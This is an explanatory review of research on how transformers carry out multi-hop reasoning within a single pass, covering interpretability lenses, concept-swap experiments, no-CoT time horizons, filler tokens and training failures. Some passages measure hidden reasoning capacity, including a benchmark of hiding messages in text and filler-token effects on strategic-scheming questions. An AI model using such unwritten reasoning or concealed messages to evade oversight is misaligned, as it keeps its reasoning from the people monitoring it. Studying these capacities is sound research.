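Training may not find every function that a transformer can represent. Ten layers are enough for L₁₂ in principle, but the trained model reached only 62%. In 2024 Sanford and colleagues called it an open question why training finds their doubling solution at all. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies training theoretically on a related task, in which a single layer must grow with the number of links in a graph just to find the one point that a given point leads to. Depth and performance were closely related in the experiments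 on permutations, lookups and blocks, but each experiment trained small models on one artificial task, with examples that rewarded an exact algorithm. Ordinary text contains far fewer long chains of this kind, and a language model that could represent the doubling scheme may never learn it.

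## Can intermediate steps of reasoning be seen inside a single pass?

Ordinary text often requires short chains of lookups, but rarely long ones. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a reader combines the facts that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs. Researchers call this a two-hop question and "spider" the bridge entity, because it links the two facts without appearing in the question or the answer. If a language model answers "8" in a single pass, its layers may have worked out "spider" on the way, or the model may have reached "8" without it.

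### Why a correct answer proves little

A model that skips the bridge entity takes a shortcut, a direct link from question to answer. Many texts about web-spinning animals also mention eight legs, so a model could learn to associate the two without the intermediate step of identifying "spider".

Shortcuts seem to account for much of the apparent success on such questions. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning research, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when Sohee Yang and colleagues removed direct shortcuts in 2025. In the models' hidden states, Yang's group found a representation of the bridge entity when a model chained the facts, but not when the question invited a shortcut.

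The test set leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text, as well as questions a model could guess from part of the wording. The first kind is hard to identify for closed models, because outsiders cannot search their training data and have to use public text collections instead.

Another way is to ask for each fact separately. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept a correct answer only if the model also knew each fact behind it. However, a model that knows these facts may still use a direct link between question and answer. Earlier work cited there tested this by removing the first fact from a model's knowledge, and the model could still answer some of the questions.

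Models also take shortcuts in arithmetic. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which models often treated operations as if their order did not matter, even when it did. This worked as long as all the problems followed one template, but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

### The first look inside

An earlier paper by Sohee Yang and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), tested the two hops separately. For the first hop, they checked whether describing the bridge entity strengthened the signal for its name in the hidden states more than describing something else did. For the second, they strengthened that signal artificially and checked whether the answer moved closer to the one the model gave when the question named the bridge entity. Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to use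 it for the second hop.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024), by Eden Biran and colleagues, offered an explanation for why models fail some two-step questions. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model put it into words. In successful cases, early layers identified the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and later layers used it to find the answer. In many failures, the bridge entity emerged too late. By then, the computation may have already passed the only layers that store the second fact, and a single pass cannot return to them.

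Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and continues the pass from there. This corrected some wrong answers. It is stronger evidence than a readout because it shows that the model had the necessary information and lacked only the layers to use it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces a two-step answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influence which others on a given prompt. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path in the graph led from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both a shortcut and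 the two-step route. An attribution graph covers only one prompt and describes a simplified copy of the model, so the replacement experiment is important as a check on the model itself.

### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a much larger set of experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose title refers to a theory of conscious access in humans. Many of the experiments concern intermediate steps that the model does not write out. They rely on the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, next or later in the text.

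Suppose we add a tiny amount to one entry of the residual stream at layer l. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly shifts the final state, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with a column for each entry we could change and a row for each entry of the final state. Gurnee and colleagues computed such tables for a thousand prompts of 128 tokens and averaged them:

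Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

The average covers all prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ that are not earlier than t. This gives one matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output step:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(Norm(Jₗhₗ) · W)

The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ changes nothing.

On any one prompt, the Jacobian also reflects what the model is doing with a concept, such as counting a spider's legs. Averaging over many prompts cancels most of this and leaves the general tendency to write the word "spider". Later positions matter because models often retrieve facts before using them. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to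 be the next word. Anthropic invited the review from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

The order in which reasoning steps appear can depend on the lens. On one two-hop prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments in the layers before them. The tuned lens, which applies a trained correction at each layer, showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model and never ranked "Mars" first. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show a likely answer before the model has computed one.

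### Swapping a spider for an ant

The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question about the animal that spins webs. To test whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant". The lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream, so we can measure how far a hidden state extends along the directions for "spider" and "ant". If the values are 5 and 1, the intervention makes them 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When they made this swap at every position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

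The later layers must have looked up the number of legs for whichever animal they found, because a direct link from "spins webs" to "8" cannot explain that result.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each time swapping in a random concept of the same kind. They counted a swap as a success only if the correct answer for the new concept became the model's top choice. This happened in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage to the model would rarely produce the one answer that fits the new concept, so the successes are good evidence of two-step computation. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens direction may have poorly matched the model's representation of the concept.

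One objection is that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8". The swap would then change the answer directly, without a second step. Nanda considers a related possibility for questions about capitals, where a model might combine general notions of Frenchness and of a capital city to produce "Paris" without first identifying France.

To test whether swapping the middle concept works only because the swap carries part of the answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the middle concept or the answer at different layers. If so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the middle concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda finds this convincing overall. But on some prompts in his replication with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle concept,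 so some apparent two-hop answers may come from combining associations in parallel.

The same intervention can change the model's answers to several kinds of question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes what happened when researchers used it to replace "France" with "China" in prompts about France. The model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Success varied widely by topic. Over 192 trials with sixteen types of question, 76 swaps produced the intended answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. The model may process small numbers in a part of its state that the lens does not capture.

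In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each bridge entity without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the entity in different ways. They split each probe's direction into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept it from affecting the lens directions in later layers. A probe can therefore detect a lot of information about a bridge entity that the model barely uses to find the answer.

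Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across the most layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. This supports the view that two-hop answers depend on representations the lens can find, although the ablation does not show what each representation contributes.

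Shortcuts between facts probably don't explain another result, which involves a rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before the second line began. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model was using a planned word to choose the words leading up to it.

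### Three steps of arithmetic

The prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" has two intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer 49. Opus 4.5 answers correctly without writing any steps. Gurnee and colleagues tracked how highly the lens ranked each of the three numbers at the final position. None showed up in the first third of the model. All three then rose together before 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through, followed by 42 at about 79% and 49 only in the last few layers.

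They checked this order by a method that does not use the lens. For the first step, they averaged hidden states over many prompts in which the sum in brackets was 21, and did the same for another value, such as 25. Adding the difference between the averages to a single layer should make the model continue as if the sum were 25. The intervention changed the answer only at around 71% depth. For 42 it worked at around 79%, and for 49 only near the end. Since the two methods agree, the order is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens. (Whether models generally use more layers for longer problems is a separate question.)

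Gurnee and colleagues also built an attribution graph for Sonnet 4.5 from the lens directions and used swaps to test its main links. The graph included a representation of "doubled", which suggests the model had merged "times" and "2" into a single operation.

| Representation | Replaced with | Model's new answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 | 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
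| doubled | tripled | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

In the first two rows, the same number, 63, led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced, because different operations remained. If a swap merely pushed the model towards writing a particular number, both rows would show the same answer.

For the first addition, 4 + 17, by contrast, swapping the representation of either number had almost no effect, and 21 appeared in the graph already computed. Most of the influence on the final answer also passed through parts of the hidden state that the lens could not identify. Nanda points out that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model computes them. For example, we can see that 21 comes before 42 without knowing how the model adds 4 and 17.

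### Answers that appear before the middle step

This order may not hold for longer chains of facts. Liu and colleagues studied questions with two to four hops in two small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer where they could read out each entity in the chain. If a model worked through the hops in order, each bridge entity should become readable before the answer.

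They looked at two places in the question: the end of the subject's name, where a model tends to retrieve facts about the subject, and the final token, where it has to produce the answer. These are the average earliest layers in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

| Hops | Bridge entities, in order, at the subject | Answer at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1, 7.4 | 4.6 |
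| 4 | 5.6, 5.6, 4.1 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer, as expected. With three hops, the answer becomes readable before the second bridge entity, and with four, before the first two bridge entities. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common as the number of hops grows. Their averages for GPT-J are less clear. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 9.5 on average, after all three bridge entities at the subject, but GPT-J answered only 42 of these questions correctly.

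They explain the inversion by proposing that a model first recalls many loosely related facts and then extracts the relevant one. In the early layers, feed-forward sublayers retrieve facts associated with the subject and, at the end of the question, likely answers based on its overall wording. In deeper layers, attention selects the answer from these. A question that mentions an author, a country and a capital might make a particular city a likely answer before the model has identified the author. On this account, the orderly chains in earlier studies are only the most probable route through the recalled facts, and a shortcut occurs when the early guess decides the answer.

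Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early guess affects the model's answer. They ran the model with noise added to the subject's embedding, then copied single hidden states from that run into a normal one and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the end of the question lowered the probability more than replacing states at the subject, especially on questions with more hops. In the stronger Llama 3 8B, it lowered the probability much less than replacing states at the subject. The early guess therefore seems to influence the weaker model's answers, but there is little evidence that it drives the answers of better models.

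Their readouts also need some caution. Patchscopes prompts the model to describe a hidden state, and the prompt includes example descriptions such as "Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation". Even if the state represents only Samsung, the description may mention South Korea, because the model can retrieve that fact while writing the description, after the moment the experiment was meant to examine. Liu and colleagues filter out some spurious matches, but this does not establish whether the original pass had already retrieved the fact.

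The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues found no inversion on two-hop questions, and Gurnee and colleagues used only two-hop questions in their systematic swaps, on much larger models. The arithmetic example has more steps, but a model is less likely to have an association between "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" and 49 than between a famous author and a city. Even in that example, 49 began to rise in the readout before 21 reached the top. Models probably make early guesses and also compute intermediate results, in proportions that depend on the question. A swap experiment on three- and four-hop facts in a large model would help show how much each contributes.

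Models often answer incorrectly even when they know every fact in a chain. On questions where Llama 3 8B knew all the facts, it got 59% right with two hops and 41% each with three and four. The figures for GPT-J were 44%, 27% and 19%. In the failures, Liu and colleagues found weaker early recall of the later facts, and the answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities in the deeper layers. Training often does not produce reliable chaining. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes this partly to upper layers that specialise in converting representations rather than reasoning with them.

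### What the Jacobian lens misses

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token in the vocabulary, so it can identify only concepts whose names are a single token. When the bridge entity was photosynthesis, it showed at best the fragment "phot". In tests with bridge entities of one to four tokens, its success fell sharply as the names got longer. A missing word in the readout is therefore weak evidence that a model skipped a step.

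Gurnee and colleagues tried a template lens, which derives a direction for a whole word from passages that lead up to it. It covers about 12,700 common words and worked about equally well for short and long names. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German". Swapping only the directions for the first fragments of the names did not work. However, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, like the tuned lens, so it is less useful for establishing the order of steps.

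Both lenses list words without showing how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together because the model has combined them into a fact, or because they are associated. Nanda also expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives, and so recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Swaps can confirm that a concept affects the answer, but errors in the directions they use also affect their results.

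Nanda's team replicated the core findings on Qwen with only 25 prompts, but *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Ranking the correct answer is a somewhat unfair test of the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues also found worse at predicting a model's final output, even where it was better at showing intermediate steps. They do not know whether small models have the same kind of intermediate representations, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019.

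The lens still reveals least in the early layers, where it gives mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presents a variant that produces fewer incoherent words there and sometimes finds concepts that the Jacobian lens never shows. At least some of the noise therefore comes from the lens itself, and a model may begin its first step of reasoning earlier than the published readouts suggest.

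## How much can a model work out before it writes anything?

Swap experiments show that models can carry out two or three steps in a single pass, but these experiments use only questions that researchers picked for the purpose. To find out how far one-pass reasoning goes in general, researchers give a model many tasks of varying difficulty, don't let it write any steps, and see where it begins to fail.

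### Reasoning measured in human minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) reports the largest measurement of this kind, covering 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks test mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. Benchmark-specific prompts and constraints on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

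Their measure of difficulty is the time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a · ln(t / h)

Here p is the model's success rate, t is the time the task takes a human, and a is a negative number that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

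GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled roughly every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on human times. They gave each question eight times to o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, and recorded the fewest tokens it used to solve the question. GPT-5.5 solved half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon on this measure doubled every 437 days. The similar pace suggests that the trend is not just due to the estimated human times. Models allowed to write out their steps have improved about twice as fast on software tasks, and the two trends separated after GPT-4.

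The three-minute figure is very rough. Its 95% interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up that used the same tests.

Memorisation could make the horizon too long, since a model that remembers an answer does not need to work it out. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, checks for this by testing whether a model fails more often on harder problems, as it should if it reasons its way to the answers. On three well-known collections of competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without writing any steps, and its success was unrelated to difficulty. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of memorisation and compiled a set of 907 less familiar problems, on which success did fall with difficulty. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their own suite includes some factual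 recall questions, so their horizon measures knowledge as well as reasoning.

Tests that force a short answer may underestimate how much a model can work out before it writes anything. Recent models have learned to reason in writing, so having to answer immediately is unfamiliar to them. Better prompts might bring out more ability than the tests found.

### The jump to GPT-6 Astra

Extrapolating the trend gave a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to have passed the first figure already and may have passed the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured Astra's one-pass horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the result might be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems in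 training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes on a broader range of tasks, but this depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used, so there were too few failures to show where its limit lies. A fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper bound. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate was 43 minutes. With no imaginary benchmarks, and without the real ones that Astra had nearly mastered, it was 9 minutes.

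The scores are firmer evidence than any of these horizons:

| Benchmark, no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Part of the difference may come from the prompt. Astra received a new instruction to answer from "immediate-recall mode", which helped it perform without written steps, while GPT-5.5 had the older prompts. But the prompt seems unlikely to explain the whole rise from 1% to 55%.

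A 50% horizon is also a weak measure of reliability. In the fit that gives 19 minutes, the slope a is about −0.55, so the odds of success fall by a factor of only 3.6 when a task takes people ten times as long. Success therefore changes slowly with task length on both sides of the horizon, and the fit puts Astra at 80% success only on tasks that take people about a minute and a half.

### Minutes are not steps

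A task can take a person half an hour because it needs many sequential steps, or because it involves a lot of calculation that a network can do in parallel. The time a person takes does not distinguish between these cases, and the number of layers limits only the number of sequential steps.

Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested sequential steps more directly with 24 prompts, many of them newly written to rule out memorised answers. One prompt starts from Belgrade and requires three steps: find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then replaced "Belgrade" with descriptions that each add another step.

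| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so the small differences mean little. In the last row, however, Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it first had to use the fact of where Einstein was born. It almost certainly knows that fact, so the problem seems to be the length of the chain. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. The questions Astra gets wrong would probably take people who know the facts less than two minutes, far less than its supposed horizon.

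Chains are easier when the prompt lists the links, because Sanford and colleagues' doubling method then needs only five layers for ten hops. When the facts are stored in the weights instead, the model usually has to identify one entity before it can look up the next. This difference may explain why Astra made no mistakes on a lookup benchmark with chains of up to ten hops but struggled with a six-step chain from Einstein to an element.

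The reason Astra does so much better than Sol is unclear. Subramani suspects that Astra runs its layers more than once in each pass, but OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model, and Raschka treats reports about Astra's architecture as rumours.

### Computing on dots

A model can also work out more before it answers if the prompt includes meaningless text, which researchers call filler tokens. In Greenblatt's main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer each of the 907 competition problems immediately, and got 45% right. It got 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Rows of dots gave 50% and placeholder Latin 51%, so the content of the filler hardly mattered. Repeating the problem five times also gave 51%.

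Every token, even a dot, has its own residual stream, which passes through all the layers. At a dot placed after the question, the model can attend to the question, look up a fact or do part of a calculation, and store the result so that it is available to the answer position. Three hundred extra tokens give the model three hundred more positions at which to do this.

Like any longer input, however, filler dots add no sequential steps. Suppose a useful number first appears at a dot's position after layer 40 of a 60-layer model. The answer position can pick it up in layer 41 at the earliest, which leaves 20 layers for using it. If the model instead wrote the number out as a token, later positions could use it from layer 1. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it cannot carry a result back to layer 1, even if the model writes the dot itself. In complexity terms, a fixed-depth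 transformer with padding remains within TC0.

Models have not always been able to use this extra space. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots in a commercial model and saw no benefit. A year later Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only with training designed for it. Claude 3 Opus is the earliest model in which Greenblatt measured a benefit, and some later models still don't benefit. On generated arithmetic problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%, made no clear difference to GPT-4.1's, and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53% to 32%. Repeating the problem, however, helped Gemini 3 Pro a great deal. Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so the gains may be limited to arithmetic.

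Later results suggest that they are not. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave filler to two large open models on four kinds of question, including one about the letters in a name.

| Question | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
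| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A short chain of equations with invented variables | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question did not help, which would be expected if the model uses the dots to process the question. The attention patterns are also consistent with this explanation. In a middle layer of DeepSeek V3, the answer position normally gives about 16% of its attention to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%, and the answer position attended to the dots instead, while the dots attended to the question.

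When the model added two atomic numbers, the logit lens showed the first number in the early dots, the second in later ones, and their total in the last layers just before the answer. Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the answer depends on this content. They ran two questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the keys and values stored at the dots in the first run with those from the second. The second question's answer rose from about 96th place among the candidates to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For the atomic numbers, the 12 positions where the lens could read the first number accounted for 93% of the effect.

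The researchers could also recover hidden values without knowing the right answers. Their method lists the words that stand out in the hidden states at the dots, then asks a second language model, the judge, to infer what the first was computing. With the better of the two judges they tried, the method found the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases in which the first model had answered correctly. The judge relied partly on context, such as the names of chemical elements in the list. When the researchers left only the numbers in the list, its success rate at finding both atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%.

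It is odd that the chain of equations gained the most, because each of its steps needs the one before, and dots add no steps in sequence. A comparison of the hidden states offers a partial explanation. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without them, but spread over many positions. Models may therefore have enough layers for the chain already and use the extra positions to carry out each step more reliably. (The comparison was visual and covered only this one task, so it is suggestive at best.)

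*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that filler also raised the model's score on competition mathematics, by about 12 percentage points when the filler was the numbers from 1 to 500. But on questions about strategic scheming with numerical answers, filler that counted to ten lowered its score by 14 points. A horizon measured without filler can therefore understate what a model is able to do without writing out its reasoning.

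### Two known facts that do not connect

When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers incorrectly, the dots often still held both numbers but not their total. The model had found the facts but failed to combine them. The same failure occurs with chains of facts, and adding layers or positions doesn't always fix it, because part of the problem arises in training.

In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly which facts the models had seen together. The models learned to chain facts only when training continued long after memorisation, and even then they failed with facts that had never occurred in a chain. Mikita Balesni and colleagues also studied models that had learned two facts separately. The failure to combine such facts is now called the two-hop curse.

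*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, builds on Wang's design to find out where two-hop reasoning fails. The researchers made up 2,000 entities and gave each 20 facts. An eight-layer transformer learned all 40,000 facts as single questions. It also practised two-hop questions, but 5% of the facts were left out of these throughout training.

After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if it had practised the second fact in chains, whether or not it had practised the first fact that way. If the second fact had only appeared by itself, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could correctly answer a single question about that fact.

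Take two invented facts, that Ada's teacher is Boris and that Boris was born in Corin. The paper's explanation for the failure goes as follows:

1. In the single question "Where was Boris born?", the name Boris enters at the bottom of the model. The lower layers look up the birthplace, and by layer 5 the state already represents Corin.
2. The upper layers then have little left to do. For this fact, they learn to turn a representation of Corin into the word "Corin".
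3. In "Where was Ada's teacher born?", the lower layers are busy finding the teacher. Boris appears only around layer 5, as a hidden state instead of a word.
4. The upper layers now need to look up where Boris was born. They have never done this for Boris, and the lower layers that can do it have already run.

The model thus identifies the bridge entity only after the layers that store the second fact, and in a form that the remaining layers have not been trained to use. Biran and colleagues' back-patching experiments had pointed to the first problem in ordinary language models. The new study adds that training leaves the upper layers without a copy of the second fact because questions about a single fact never require one.

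Several tests support this account. For single questions, a simple linear formula predicted the final hidden state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly, which suggests that the upper layers merely convert an answer that is already present. The formula did much worse for two-hop questions. The researchers also trained the upper layers further on the neglected facts, using hidden states instead of words as input. This greatly improved the model's answers to two-hop questions it had gotten wrong, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions.

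The other remedy was to make the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four, so that whatever is stored in the lower layers is available again higher up. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact had been missing from chains, and to 84% when both had. On real facts in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%. The shared weights also made the hidden state for Boris in the middle of the model resemble the one that the word "Boris" produces near the bottom. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, rose from about 0 to 0.81.

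### The identity bridge

An easier way to make the two forms of Boris match is to add training examples in which the input is "Boris" and the correct output is also "Boris". Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) call this the identity bridge in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They point out that nothing else in these artificial datasets shows that Boris as an answer and Boris as part of a question are the same, so a model can learn "Ada's teacher → Boris" and "Boris's birthplace → Corin" with unrelated internal features. With the added examples, models could answer two-hop questions without having been trained on any.

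To see why, they studied a model so simple that it has only one layer and attends equally to every token. Each input token contributes a fixed row of scores, one for each possible answer, and the model adds the rows together:

scores(Ada, teacher, birthplace) = M(Ada) + M(teacher) + M(birthplace)

The rows for "teacher" and "birthplace" mainly determine whether the answer is a person or a town, and the rows for people have to determine which one. The identity examples give Boris's row a peak at "Boris", and the birthplace fact gives it another at "Corin". Ada's row needs only a peak at "Boris". But gradient descent tends to produce an M with few independent patterns, so Ada's row reuses the pattern from Boris's row and gets a peak at "Corin" as well. The model then answers the two-hop question correctly. Without the identity examples, the two rows have no peak in common, so Ada's row doesn't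 get the peak at "Corin".

The remedy therefore works by creating a shortcut. The model links Ada directly to Corin, since a single layer of this kind could not take a second step. Standard GPT-2 models showed a similar pattern of scores. Lin and colleagues also examined ordinary language models after fine-tuning and found direct links between subject and answer wherever the two-hop prediction was correct. So even perfect accuracy on chains a model has never seen does not prove that it reasons in steps.

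The shortcut becomes less reliable as the number of relations that could begin a chain from each subject increases. Accuracy was close to perfect with one such relation per subject and fell steadily as the number rose to nine. Models built in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma showed the same decline as GPT-2. Starting training from smaller random weights slowed the decline in GPT-2 but did not stop it.

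Real language models have an advantage over these artificial ones because ordinary text gives them a lot of practice in copying and restating names, which Lin and colleagues suggest acts as a partial identity bridge. Common facts also appear in many contexts, including chains, so a large model has more chances to learn them in a usable form. That may be part of why Astra can answer newly invented chains at all. If so, facts that the training text mentions only once or twice should cause more trouble.

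### Why training misses multiplication

When a model fails a two-hop question, it may have too few layers left after retrieving the first fact. Multiplication is a clearer case because a small transformer can represent the solution, but ordinary training does not find it.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers with two layers and four attention heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. The model wrote the eight digits of the product, starting with the ones digit, without writing any intermediate results. With ordinary training on 80,800 examples, it got less than 1% of the products right. The same architecture reached 100% with a method called implicit chain of thought, devised by Yuntian Deng and colleagues. In this method, the training examples at first include all the written steps of the calculation. Each round of training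 removes a few more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer are left. Two layers are therefore enough for this task, and the ordinary training failed for some other reason.

To multiply 47 by 86, a person can work from right to left and keep a running sum for each place:

| Place | Products of digits | Carry | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
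| Ones | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The product is 4,042. When multiplying longer numbers, the middle digits of the answer are the hardest because they depend on the most products of single digits. With two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten of these products, including those that affect it only through carries.

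Bai and colleagues found that in the first layer of the successful model, each head attends to one digit from each number, and the model stores information about their product at that position. To write a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the products needed for it. A linear probe could read the running sum from this model's hidden states far more accurately than from those of the model that failed.

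The failed model learned the first two digits and the last one quickly, and the third from the right later. It never learned the four digits in between, and training for 60 rounds instead of 13 made no difference. A likely reason is that gradient descent works by small improvements, and here a small improvement in the method barely improves the answers. If a model includes only nine of the ten products, its running sum may be close, but the final digit of that sum will usually be wrong.

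Bai and colleagues solved the problem with an extra training signal. They trained two heads in the second layer to predict the running sum at each digit, with a penalty that grew with the error, so the model could improve by getting closer to the right sum. The two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without seeing a written calculation.

In their experiments, adding layers alone was not enough, since a model with 12 layers and eight heads also stayed at about 1% under ordinary training. Two layers were enough once the training rewarded the right intermediate quantity. They conclude that scale does not help, but this goes too far, because they also cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning on multiplication. A larger model can apparently find most of the solution without that help.

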